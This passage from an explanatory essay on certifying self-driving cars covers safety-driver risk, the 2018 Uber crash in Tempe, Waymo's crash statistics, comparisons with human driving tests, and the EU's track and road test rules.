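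The risk also depends on how severe the errors are. Templeton put the death rate for human drivers at roughly one per 80 million miles. If one uncorrected error in 100 killed somebody, the test car would cause a death every 100 million miles, slightly better than the human rate. If one in 20 did, it would cause one every 20 million miles, four times the human rate. An ADS that tends to miss pedestrians on fast roads could easily reach the higher rate.

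One serious error every 10,000 miles may also be optimistic for an early prototype. Simpson reported that, in figures companies filed in January 2018, Waymo's test cars had one disengagement every 5,596 miles and Cruise's had one every 1,254 miles. A disengagement means that the ADS stopped driving or the safety driver took over. Many are harmless, so these aren't rates of serious error. But if all of Cruise's had been serious, its safety drivers would have had to catch all but about one in 800 to keep uncorrected errors to one per million miles.

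The calculation's weakest assumption is that the two failures are independent. Templeton thought they should be "reasonably independent", because safety drivers may concentrate harder in complicated traffic, where the car is more likely to make a mistake. But he also recognised that drivers grow complacent as the car improves. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treated this as a central difficulty, since a more mature ADS is harder for a person to supervise. The made-up figures below show how a better ADS could make testing more dangerous for a while.

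| Miles between serious ADS errors | Share of errors the safety driver misses | Uncorrected errors per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 5 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |

Templeton called the middle of this range a possible "valley of danger". A company that relaxes supervision because its cars rarely need help may be doing so when the risk is highest.

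Conditions that cause the ADS to make errors can also make the safety driver more likely to miss them. Suppose the ADS makes 100 serious errors per million miles, and a fifth of the driving is on quiet, dark roads, where the driver misses 5% of errors. The driver misses almost none elsewhere. If the errors are spread evenly across all the driving, the driver misses about 1% of them, or one per million miles. But if they all happen on the dark roads, the driver misses 5%, or five per million miles.

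A closed-track study cited in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) supports the concern about attention. People in partly automated cars looked away and did other things, such as reading, significantly more than a control group, and measures to counter distraction helped somewhat. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) names fatigue, distraction, too much trust in the automation and long hours as the main causes of inattention, and recommends systems that watch the safety driver and give immediate alerts. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, doubted that companies could introduce an ADS in stages with people as the backup.

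Google also took the early precaution of putting two people in each car. One watches the road constantly while the other monitors the software and looks up often. Templeton argued that having a colleague in the car makes the work less boring and makes the driver unlikely to lose concentration completely.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own automated driving system, was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry road with street lights. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system did.

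| Seconds before impact | What the ADS did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the ADS classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected an unknown object, which the ADS assumed was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The ADS switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
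| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's path, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back its braking |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The safety driver took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman well in advance, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was walking steadily across the road. It also didn't assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. It could predict a crossing from someone's movement only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

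Uber had also programmed the ADS to wait one second before responding to an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and to leave emergencies to the safety driver. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within set limits, not just to reduce the impact. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres away when it recognised the emergency. To stop in that distance, it needed to brake immediately at about 8.4 m/s². Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9.0 m/s² on that road, but Uber's limit was 7 m/s².

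The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the collision, but Uber disabled it whenever the ADS was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber overcame these technical problems by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo to settle which system took priority.

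The last protection was the safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down again six seconds before impact and didn't look up until one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash.

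NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's management of the risk. The company had cameras facing its safety drivers but rarely checked the video. In the autumn of 2017, it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The driver had completed the route 73 times with the ADS driving. NTSB described her behaviour as a typical effect of automation complacency, and cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare.

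There was little warning of the Tempe crash in Uber's crash record. From September 2016 until then, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car.

### Whether a closed course would have exposed the fault

Uber already had a closed course with motorised dummies, where it trained safety drivers to watch for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Its safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. The hazard was therefore known, and Uber could have staged it for the ADS before sending the system to Tempe.

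An ordinary pedestrian test might not have revealed the classification problem, because the software might have recognised a dummy without a bicycle as a pedestrian throughout, predicted its path and braked in time. The Michigan scenarios do not include a person pushing a bicycle or any driving at night.

However, a hard pedestrian test would almost certainly have exposed the delay in braking. On the Michigan scale, a case becomes high-risk for a car doing 20 mph when the pedestrian steps out about 10.6 metres ahead. Uber limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have needed about 11.4 metres to stop. The software would have treated the case as an emergency and waited a second. The car would have travelled 8.9 of the 10.6 metres in that second, then hit any dummy still in its path.

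A compulsory course with such cases would therefore probably have kept this version of the software off public roads, or forced Uber to fix the braking first. Uber could have objected that emergencies were the safety driver's job. If the examiners had accepted that and tested the car and driver together, the pair might well have passed, because almost anyone would pay attention during an exam. It is much harder to test the driver's attention on her 74th trip round a familiar route, at ten at night, and regular checks of the camera footage would have revealed more about it.

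After the crash, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-created it on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 travelling at the same speed either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Testers can evidently stage this hazard, and an examiner who had done so before March 2018 would have had good reason to ask why Uber's ADS did worse than the XC90's standard equipment, which it had switched off.

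A track test alone would not have made the later road driving safe. The NTSB told the US Department of Transportation in 2018 that on-road testing by manufacturers "cannot serve to demonstrate safety", and that manufacturers should define what makes a system safe before pilot tests on the road. It also recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal system for managing safety risks.

### Releasing an ADS in stages

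Uber returned to public roads in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the safety driver looked away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, newer software recognised the woman 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The simulation suggests Uber had fixed the faults behind the crash, but it is much weaker evidence that the software could handle hazards Uber hadn't studied.

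The Pittsburgh loop shows the first stage of a cautious release, in which the company limits the area, speed and weather so that the ADS meets fewer hazards and does less harm if it fails. Later stages remove the safety driver, admit passengers and add new areas. If something goes wrong, the company can go back a stage, as Waymo has on freeways.

Removing the safety driver is the biggest step in on-road testing. In the earlier example, it would raise the rate of uncorrected errors from one per million miles to one per 10,000, so the ADS would have to become 100 times more reliable to keep the risk the same. Supervised driving can't fully show whether the ADS has improved that much, because when a safety driver takes over, nobody sees whether the car would have corrected itself. The developer has to estimate the outcome in simulation.

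Waymo says it evaluates every new version against set criteria before release and supports its decision with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It later checks that process against crash data from the road.

The expansion can be fast. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, Waymo's total mileage without a human driver rose from 220.6 million to 271.3 million, about 3.9 million miles a week. The total rose 14% in Phoenix, one of its oldest markets, and 60% in Atlanta, according to Waymo's figures. Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area still account for 89% of all the miles, so the combined record is mostly evidence about those three places.

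### Waymo's safety record

Those 271.3 million miles come from cars in service, not from development driving. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Its own cars were in about three, or 95% fewer. With so few crashes, the true rate is uncertain, but even the top of the 95% range, about nine crashes, would be 85% below the human figure. Overall, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. The table shows the main crash types.

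| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

In a similar comparison at 56.7 million miles, Waymo found reductions of 96% at junctions, 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists. The reductions have therefore persisted as the fleet has grown.

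Rear-end crashes have the smallest reduction in the table, with 88 crashes against an expected 169. Half the vehicles in a typical rear-end crash are in front, so in about 84 of the expected 169 the vehicle would be hit from behind. If other drivers ran into the Waymo car in nearly all of the 88 crashes, Waymo's cars get hit from behind about as often as other cars but hardly ever hit the car ahead. The published totals don't separate these two kinds of crash.

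No track test could have produced these figures, because they depend on how often the cars meet each hazard and how other people respond to the cars. Whether the figures are fair depends on the human benchmark. Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports NHTSA requires and counts crashes regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police reports and traffic estimates from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

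It also assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, which raises the estimated human injury crash rate by almost half. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figure for serious injuries isn't adjusted this way.

The reduction varies between cities, largely because the human benchmarks do. In San Francisco, Waymo's injury crash rate is 0.67 per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 6.71, a reduction of 90%. In Los Angeles, the rates are 0.86 and 2.49, a reduction of 65%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate of unreported crashes may not suit both cities equally well.

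The comparison is less exact than one with people driving identical routes, which is how Quartz (2026) describes it. Waymo can't match the time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. If its cars do more late-night driving than the average person, the comparison makes them look less safe than they are, and if they do less, it makes them look safer. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow.

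Quartz also reports analysts' objections that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. At the national rate for human drivers, there would have been only about three deaths over the same distance.

Critics also object that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars. Waymo replies that its cars share the road with this traffic. It also cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles that used a stricter benchmark of newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars. No equally good benchmark exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

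The statistics also omit failures that don't injure anyone. A Waymo that passes a stopped school bus or delays an ambulance doesn't raise the company's injury crash rate unless a crash follows. The figures also combine many software versions, so millions of miles driven on earlier versions could mask the effect of a faulty update.

People draw different conclusions from this record. Bruce Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025) quotes a neurosurgeon who called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" and wanted their use expanded rapidly, just as doctors end a trial early when a treatment is clearly working. It also quotes an author who objected that regulators would halt a drug trial that had caused as many deaths as autonomous vehicles have.

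The objection is statistically weak. Doctors judge a drug by whether patients do better with it than without it, and by that measure Waymo's results are very good. But those results come from one company's mature system and don't justify putting another company's prototype on the road. Patients also agree to join a drug trial, whereas the woman in Tempe had not agreed to take part in Uber's road test.

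## The argument that human drivers are tested on real roads

Learner drivers, like self-driving cars being tested on public roads, share the road with people who never agreed to take part, yet few people object to learners. Both sides in the debate over testing self-driving cars cite this comparison but draw opposite conclusions.

Some people argue that a closed course can never be enough. Examiners license people only after watching them drive in real traffic, because they can't see how someone copes with other road users on an empty site. Supporters of this argument say a machine that does the same job should be tested in the same place. They assume that examiners can learn something in traffic that they can't learn on a course, and that they can learn as much about a machine from a short drive as they can about a person.

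Some people argue that because a 16-year-old can get a licence after a brief road exam, an autonomous vehicle that does at least as well in that exam should get one too. This assumes that the exam measures most of what makes a driver safe, and that a person and a vehicle with the same result will be about equally safe afterwards.

Some well-known calls for a test rely on neither argument. EE Times (2019) quotes a New York Times opinion piece, "A 16-Year-Old Needs a License. Shouldn't a Self-Driving Car?", which argued that people take driving tests because their abilities differ, and that self-driving systems differ too. The World Economic Forum's *Self-driving cars could have to pass a driving test* (2018) argued that governments already test cars as machines and people as drivers, so a self-driving car, which is both machine and driver, should pass both kinds of test. These are good reasons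 to have a test, but they don't establish where it should take place or what a pass should permit.

### What a human driving test contains

The British car test involves about 40 minutes of driving. According to the government guide *What happens during the test*, the candidate reads a number plate from 20 metres, answers two questions about vehicle safety, does one reversing exercise and drives in varied traffic, but not on motorways. For about 20 minutes the candidate follows road signs or a satnav instead of the examiner's directions. Test routes are not published. According to *Driving test faults and your result*, a candidate passes with no more than 15 minor faults and no serious (potentially dangerous) or dangerous faults.

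The only emergency staged in this test is an emergency stop, which most candidates never do. In *Making adjustments to the driving test* (2025), Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency announced that examiners would ask for it in one test in seven instead of one in three. The agency also cut the number of ordinary stops from four to three and allowed independent driving to last the whole test. It wanted the test to resemble everyday driving and cover more fast roads, where new drivers face some of their greatest risks. According to *Trialling changes to the driving test*, having to find four slower places for the ordinary stops limited how far examiners could go and how many fast roads they could reach.

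An examiner on public roads therefore has to give up some staged exercises to include more varied traffic, and Britain has chosen to do so. The agency called its five-month trial a success, but its announcement cites examiners' comments and no crash figures.

Some human driving tests take place partly on a closed site. British motorcyclists do their emergency stop on one, at 31 mph or more, and *Motorcycle and moped tests* states that they must pass there before taking the road test. A likely reason is that an examiner can't sit beside a motorcyclist and brake if needed. In Japan, according to I-Drive's *From Enrollment to Graduation*, driving-school students spend at least their first 12 hours at the wheel on the school's own course. They need a learner's licence before practising on the road.

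Some American states moved the whole driving test off the road during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Rhode Island Division of Motor Vehicles' *Road Tests* describes a closed-course test, introduced in June 2020, with the examiner outside the car. Public Radio East reported that North Carolina tested teenagers on turning, parking and basic skills in large parking lots.

| Licence | Off the road | On the road |
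|---|---|---|
| British car | No separate test | About 40 minutes |
| British motorcycle | About 20 minutes, including a slalom, an emergency stop and hazard avoidance | A ride with the examiner usually following on another motorcycle, including about 10 minutes of independent riding |
| Japanese car | A driving test for the learner's licence | More than five accompanied practice drives, then the full test |
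| New Jersey car | Optional screening of basic skills | A test on public streets "where practicable and feasible" |
| Rhode Island car, from June 2020 | A four-part skills test | No road section in the modified test |

The motorcycle details come from *Module 1 off-road test* and *Module 2 on-road test*. The Japanese sequence is in the Kanagawa Prefectural Police's *Taking the written and driving test for ordinary passenger vehicles*, and the American legal wording is in the New Jersey Legislature's *P.L.2016, CHAPTER 41*.

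So human drivers are not always tested on real roads. Japan and Britain use a closed course as a first step but still require a drive in traffic. Rhode Island dropped the drive in traffic to protect applicants and examiners from infection and to restart a suspended service. Its decision shows that a state can license people from a closed course, but not that the course identifies unsafe drivers as well as a road test does. Comparing the crash records of people who passed before and after the change would help test this, although the pandemic also altered traffic.

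### Whether passing predicts safe driving

Few candidates crash during a driving test, so examiners have to judge them on smaller faults. At an assumed average of 20 mph, a 40-minute test covers about 13 miles. In the Michigan team's simulated traffic, Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Even at that rate, it would complete 13 miles without a crash 96% of the time.

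A learner driver who keeps drifting towards the kerb, or brakes late for traffic lights, probably has other weaknesses too. Software's abilities can be much more uneven than a person's. Autoware passed every test case with a pedestrian at a crosswalk but failed most of those with a pedestrian elsewhere, so an examiner who saw it meet pedestrians only at crosswalks would have missed this weakness.

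Wisconsin provides some large-scale evidence about what happens without a road exam. The state let learners skip it under a pilot programme that ended in December 2023. Its Department of Motor Vehicles had authorised about 171,794 waivers by then and found "no negative effect" on safety, according to Network for Public Health Law's *Adjustments in Novice Driver Licensing Processes during the COVID 19 Pandemic* (2024). Some driving instructors disagreed. One in Milwaukee, with 19 years' experience, said the programme had let many people get a licence before they were ready to drive.

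Wisconsin's finding doesn't show that driving tests are useless, because the state replaced the exam with other requirements. According to a fact sheet from the University of Maryland School of Law, learners needed driver education, practical lessons and at least 50 hours of practice with a parent or sponsor, who had to sign the waiver. Many of these learners would have passed anyway. If a quarter would have failed at first, and those learners had 20% more crashes than the others, skipping the exam would raise the whole group's crashes by at most 5%, which would be hard to separate from the pandemic's effects on traffic.

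Georgia had much less time to learn from its road-test waiver. Star Tribune's *Suspended road tests give teens easier route to licenses* reports that about 20,000 teenagers received waivers in less than three weeks, before the governor ordered them to take the test. Sarah Casto, a driving instructor who had petitioned against the waiver, called the exam the last chance for a professional to see whether teenagers can make decisions without help.

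The exam may also make roads safer by giving learners a reason to practise. According to a briefing from the University of North Carolina, teenagers would probably practise less if the state removed the exam. This benefit doesn't fully carry over to software. A teenager who prepares by driving around town gains experience that is useful elsewhere, but a developer can improve a system's result by training it on the test's own scenarios, without necessarily improving how it drives elsewhere.

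Passing a road test doesn't mean a new driver is as safe as an experienced one. Claims Journal's *Teens Who Receive Challenging Road Tests May Be Less Prone to Crashes* (2018) reports that teenagers' crash rates peak as they move from a learner's permit to a licence. This is also when the supervising adult leaves the car, much as a company removes the safety driver from a robotaxi. A researcher quoted in the article wanted learners to practise more in demanding conditions before getting a licence, but warned that practice is unlikely to help if it is much too easy, much too hard or too infrequent.

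WORLD's *Learning to drive in the time of COVID-19* cites an AAA estimate that new teenage drivers are three times as likely as adults to be in a fatal crash. It also cites a 2018 NHTSA report in which teenagers made up 5.3% of licensed drivers but 8% of drivers in fatal crashes, or about one and a half times the average risk per licensed driver. The two figures cover different groups, since the NHTSA figures include many teenagers who have been driving for a year or two.

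States restrict new drivers as well as testing them. The UNC Highway Safety Research Center credits North Carolina's graduated licensing, which phases in full driving rights, with cutting crashes among 16-year-olds by 38% and serious and fatal injuries by 46%. The system includes a road test, so these figures can't isolate the benefit of the restrictions. But American states don't rely on a short exam alone to make teenagers safe, contrary to what the second argument assumes.

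A hazard-perception test, which British learners take as part of their theory test, covers some of what a quiet test route may miss. The candidate watches videos of traffic and responds when a danger starts to develop, such as a child moving towards the kerb. The videos can present every candidate with dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk, but the test doesn't show whether they would then brake or steer correctly.

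A reader's comment under Brad Templeton's *Safety Drivers for Robocars* proposed a similar test for software. A person would drive a car with a full set of sensors towards a fire engine parked on a private site, and engineers would then check whether the software recognised the hazard in the recordings. They would repeat this at different speeds, in darkness and on bends. This would be a cheap way to find hazards the software misses, before testing how the car responds.

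### Koopman's objection that a licence also requires being 16

Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, has opposed the second argument since December 2016. In *A Driver Test For Self-Driving Cars Isn't Enough*, an essay he reposted in 2018, he pointed out that to get a licence, Americans must be at least 16, or their state's minimum age, as well as pass a test. A 12-year-old who drives very well and knows every traffic law still can't get a licence, and Koopman knew of no state that would let a child that age practise on public roads with an adult.

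Koopman argued that age is a proxy for judgement. Society expects a 16-year-old to notice when something is wrong, stop safely after a fault, improvise in strange situations and allow for other people's mistakes. Examiners don't check most of this. *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020) describes the birth certificate as the overlooked part of the test, because it proves that the applicant is human. People are moderately good at knowing when they don't understand a situation, and they usually become more careful. Koopman wrote that machine learning is notoriously bad at this.

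Sivak and Schoettle noticed a similar gap in 2015. Licensing tests check how sharply applicants see, but not whether they can recognise what they are looking at, presumably because everyone can. Computers at the time had so much trouble with this that websites used distorted letters to block automated programs. Computer vision has improved enormously since then, but examiners designed the human test for people, so it still omits abilities that all people have and a machine may lack.

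In a 2020 article, Koopman went through the rest of the exam and found each part harder to apply to a machine. A written test can show that a system contains the traffic rules, but the system must also handle rules that conflict. If a lorry breaks down on a two-lane road, for example, most drivers will eventually cross the double yellow line to get past it. Sivak and Schoettle had asked whether a self-driving car should pass its test by obeying the law or by breaking it as people do. They gave the example of a car joining a motorway at the speed limit when other traffic is going much faster.

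The road section of a human driving test leaves out most emergencies. Koopman asked whether readers' own tests had included a skid, a burst tyre, failed brakes or another car running a red light. A car did run a red light during his own test, but only by chance. EE Times gives the less dramatic example of a mattress strapped to the roof of the vehicle ahead. If it looked loose, a sensible driver would hang back before it fell, although their driving test is unlikely to have covered this.

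In place of "being 16", he wanted evidence of sound engineering before a self-driving car got even the equivalent of a learner's permit. He compared self-driving cars with aircraft. Engineers design aircraft to be safe and use tests to confirm that the design process worked, rather than certifying an aircraft because it flew without crashing. Finishing a test without a crash can't prove that a system is safe, although a crash can prove that it is unsafe.

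The 2018 version of Koopman's essay adds that a road test should certainly be part of the process. In a paper that year, he and Michael Wagner proposed a plan that included a "driver test" and monitoring throughout the vehicle's life. They also wanted engineers to be able to check the system's internal data to make sure it passes for the right reason. Otherwise, a car could pass a braking test, for example, by detecting only the platform under a dummy.

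Koopman acknowledged that age is an imperfect guide to maturity, and a sceptic could add that being 16 isn't much of a safeguard, given how often teenagers crash. But his objection requires only that teenagers fail in familiar ways, such as speeding or looking at a phone, which parents, police and insurers know to expect. The Waymo that detected floodwater, slowed down and then drove into it made a mistake that people also make. The Cruise car that drove off with a pedestrian underneath it better illustrates his concern, because a person who felt the collision would probably have got out to look.

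Sound engineering is also only indirect evidence of safe driving. Waymo evaluates every new version against set criteria, but its August 2025 release still made its cars drive past stopped school buses. A long record in traffic is more direct evidence of how a system handles the unexpected, and Waymo's 271.3 million miles are a much stronger answer to Koopman than any exam result. A company applying to remove its first safety driver has no such record, so an authority would have to give more weight to how the company built and checked the system.

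His objection applies to both closed courses and road exams, because neither can include a situation nobody has thought of. But testers on a closed course can stage more of the emergencies on his list, such as a car running a red light.

### Templeton's comparison with learner drivers

Templeton defended testing unfinished self-driving cars on public roads by comparing them to learner drivers. Teenagers begin in a parking lot. *Driving in Parking Lots*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, recommends that they practise stopping, turning and reversing there until they can do so smoothly. Templeton argued that parking-lot practice very quickly stops being useful and the learner has to go out on the road. He wrote that developers of self-driving cars run into the limits of test tracks in the same way.

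Templeton compared the safety driver to a driving instructor. Many instructors' cars have a second brake pedal, and he recalled his own instructor using it when he swerved away from a passing car. Society accepts the danger from learners because they can't become good drivers otherwise. It gets more in return from a test car, he argued, because a teenager's lesson improves one driver while a test car's lesson improves every car in the fleet. Texas A&M University (2018) similarly argued that people and machines both need experience to deal with events such as a falling tree or a flash flood.

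This is an argument about learning, and it supports development driving. It doesn't show that a finished system needs to pass a road exam.

Templeton saw several weaknesses in his own comparison with learner drivers. People learn fast and start with better perception and decision-making than a robot. Companies also have billions to spend, so they can afford safer ways to learn if any exist. Supervising a prototype takes far longer than teaching a teenager. Wisconsin required 50 hours of supervised driving for a waiver, which a safety driver at the wheel 40 hours a week would reach in the second week. A good prototype may also make too few mistakes to keep its safety driver alert, as a pupil's mistakes do for an instructor.

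The fleet does benefit, but less completely than Templeton suggested when he wrote that every improvement goes into all the cars "forever". A later update can undo an improvement, as Waymo's school bus problem shows. The lesson also stays within one company unless it shares the details. Templeton proposed a large library of simulated scenarios, drawn from every team's experience, so that developers could test many more unusual situations before going on the road. If one company's near-miss with a cyclist became a test case for all of them, fewer prototypes would have to learn to handle that situation around real cyclists.

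### Identical drivers and repeatable tests

Fleet-wide learning is also dangerous, because a fault can spread as widely as an improvement. Suppose each of 1,000 newly licensed people has an independent 1% chance of misunderstanding a temporary road layout. About ten would get it wrong. If there is a 1% chance that the software shared by 1,000 cars has a fault that makes it misread the layout, the fleet will probably have no trouble, but if the fault exists, all 1,000 cars have it. The average number of failures is ten in both cases, but the worst outcome for the fleet is a hundred times that.

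The same risk per mile also adds up to many more deaths when one system drives an entire fleet. At three times the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, a teenager driving 10,000 miles a year would be involved in a death about once every 3,000 years. Waymo's fleet, at its recent pace of about 200 million miles a year, would be involved in six or seven deaths a year. A pass mark that is tolerable for one inexperienced driver could therefore be far too low for a system that drives thousands of cars.

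An authority can examine a software version far more thoroughly than it can any one person, because the result would apply to every car with the same software and hardware. Waymo's November 2026 recall covered 4,488 vehicles. Giving that many people the British test once each would take about 3,000 hours of driving with an examiner, and an authority could devote the same time to a single software version.

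Three thousand hours of testing would be more useful on a track than in traffic. At 20 mph, a car would cover 60,000 miles on the road in that time. If it didn't crash, the 3/n rule would show only that it crashes fewer than 50 times per million miles, about 17 times the human rate in Michigan. On a track, the same time would allow 18,000 ten-minute runs. If every run were a new case drawn at random and the car passed them all, it would very probably fail fewer than one case in 6,000, though that still wouldn't be a crash rate.

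Examiners couldn't test a person by repeating the same scenario a thousand times. A learner who had met the same running child 20 times would expect the 21st, and would be exhausted long before the thousandth. Testers can reload the same software before every run, so it can't learn from the previous one. They can also test it at any hour, or simulate many runs at once. A person may also drive more carefully with an examiner in the car than alone the following week. An examiner's presence doesn't make software nervous or more careful, although a manufacturer could still program it to recognise the test.

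Autonomous vehicles also need a different rule for retakes. Rhode Island makes people wait at least 30 days after a first failure, 90 after a second and 180 after a third, so that they can practise. Waiting does not improve software that hasn't changed. If a developer could resubmit a system with an even chance of passing, the system would pass at least once in four attempts 94% of the time. An authority should count all attempts and require the developer to find the cause of a failure before trying again.

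### How much of each argument survives

Traffic does reveal things a closed course leaves out, especially how people respond to the vehicle and what happens when nobody has planned the hazards. Britain's motorcycle test and Japan's car test reflect this by following the course with a road test. But a human road test can be short because examiners already know a lot about people in general. They don't have that knowledge about a new machine, so they learn much less from 40 minutes in traffic. The human road test is therefore a better argument for extensive supervised driving, followed by monitoring in service, than for giving the machine the same exam. It doesn't show that a closed-course test would be a worse exam than a short drive around town.

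The second argument gives an authority good reason to require a safety driver in a self-driving car that can't manage a drive that a 16-year-old manages. It doesn't justify removing the safety driver from a car that passes, because a teenager's licence also depends on age and supervised practice and, in many states, carries restrictions after the test. Even with these safeguards, new drivers crash more often than experienced ones, and each drives only one car, while the same self-driving software can drive many.

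## How regulators combine track tests with road tests

The European Union's rules for self-driving vehicles are the closest equivalent to the British motorcycle test, with some exercises on a track and others in traffic. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or while parking. Under its type-approval system, a national authority must approve a design before the manufacturer can sell it.

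### The European Union's track and road lists

The regulation lists the minimum tests and assigns most of them to a track or a road.

| Place | What the vehicle has to do |
|---|---|
| Track | Keep its lane for at least five minutes, including behind a swerving vehicle; change lanes; avoid people and objects in its lane; follow a vehicle that brakes to a stop; cope with cut-ins, and with a vehicle ahead that swerves to reveal an obstacle; not brake hard for something it can safely drive over |
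| Road | Handle junctions and roundabouts; obey speed limits, signals and officers' instructions; deal with crossings, roadworks, toll stations and motorway entries and exits; park |

Most of the staged emergencies are on the track list, while the road list covers things that depend on real streets and national rules. Roadworks and officers directing traffic fit this division badly, because an examiner can't count on meeting either during a drive, but the regulation lets the manufacturer and the authority use a site that replicates the ODD instead. It also allows road tests only "without any risk to other road users", a condition that no drive in traffic can literally meet.

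The track list fills some of the gaps in the Michigan scenarios by including cyclists, motorcycles and fallen objects. The test with a harmless object, such as a manhole lid, would identify a vehicle that brakes hard for no reason. The manufacturer declares the limits of its system, and the authority then picks the speeds, positions and road curvature, much as DGITM recommended.

For cut-ins, the EU regulation requires an ADS to perform better than a human driver. It assumes that the ADS starts braking after 0.1 seconds, reaches full braking 0.3 seconds later, and slows at 6 m/s². If the gap is closing at v metres per second, the ADS must avoid a collision whenever impact is at least v/12 + 0.25 seconds away. For a vehicle doing 60 km/h and a car cutting in at 40 km/h, the threshold is 0.71 seconds, or a gap of about four metres. Under the first human-driver model in UN Regulation 157, the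 gap would have to be about ten metres. The EU requirement does not apply if the other car was visible for less than 0.72 seconds before cutting in, and it assumes gentler braking if passengers are standing.

The pass mark for pedestrians is less consistent. At up to 60 km/h, the ADS must avoid anyone in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If the pedestrian is hidden, the ADS only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. Waymo's car in Santa Monica slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, a reduction of roughly 18 km/h, so it might have narrowly failed. A car that slowed from 50 km/h to 30 km/h would pass, although it would hit the child about three times as fast as Waymo's did. The regulation also requires anticipatory driving around hidden pedestrians, but sets no numerical standard for it. A limit on impact speed would better reward cautious driving.

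### Who runs the European tests

EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires the authority to conduct or witness at least the listed tests, and doesn't allow it to approve a vehicle on simulation alone. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), guidance for the Commission's research centre, interprets this loosely. Under this guidance, the manufacturer runs most of the tests, and the authority checks the evidence and selects which tests to conduct or witness. The authority has to do some physical testing, but decides how much. The guidance isn't binding, and the regulation prevails where the two conflict.

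This discretion matters most on the road, where the regulation sets no minimum distance or duration. One authority could approve a vehicle after a week of driving in traffic, and another after an afternoon. The authority also does not have to drive the vehicle in every country where it will operate. Ciuffo and colleagues say that the authority must evaluate evidence that the vehicle complies with each country's traffic rules, but that the manufacturer can supply this evidence. A fixed minimum drive in each country would be a sensible addition.

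The tests are only one part of the assessment. The authority also reviews the manufacturer's hazard analysis and audits its safety management system, the procedures it uses to find, track and fix safety problems. The certificate for that system lasts up to three years. The authority's checks must also cover lost connections and missing remote operators.

A footnote in the regulation gives a suggested target of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. At an illustrative average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, less than half the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that it meets the target. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running 12 hours a day would take more than four and a half years to reach that total, so no authority can check the target by testing before approval.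 Authorities have to rely on the manufacturer's argument and then on data from vehicles in use.

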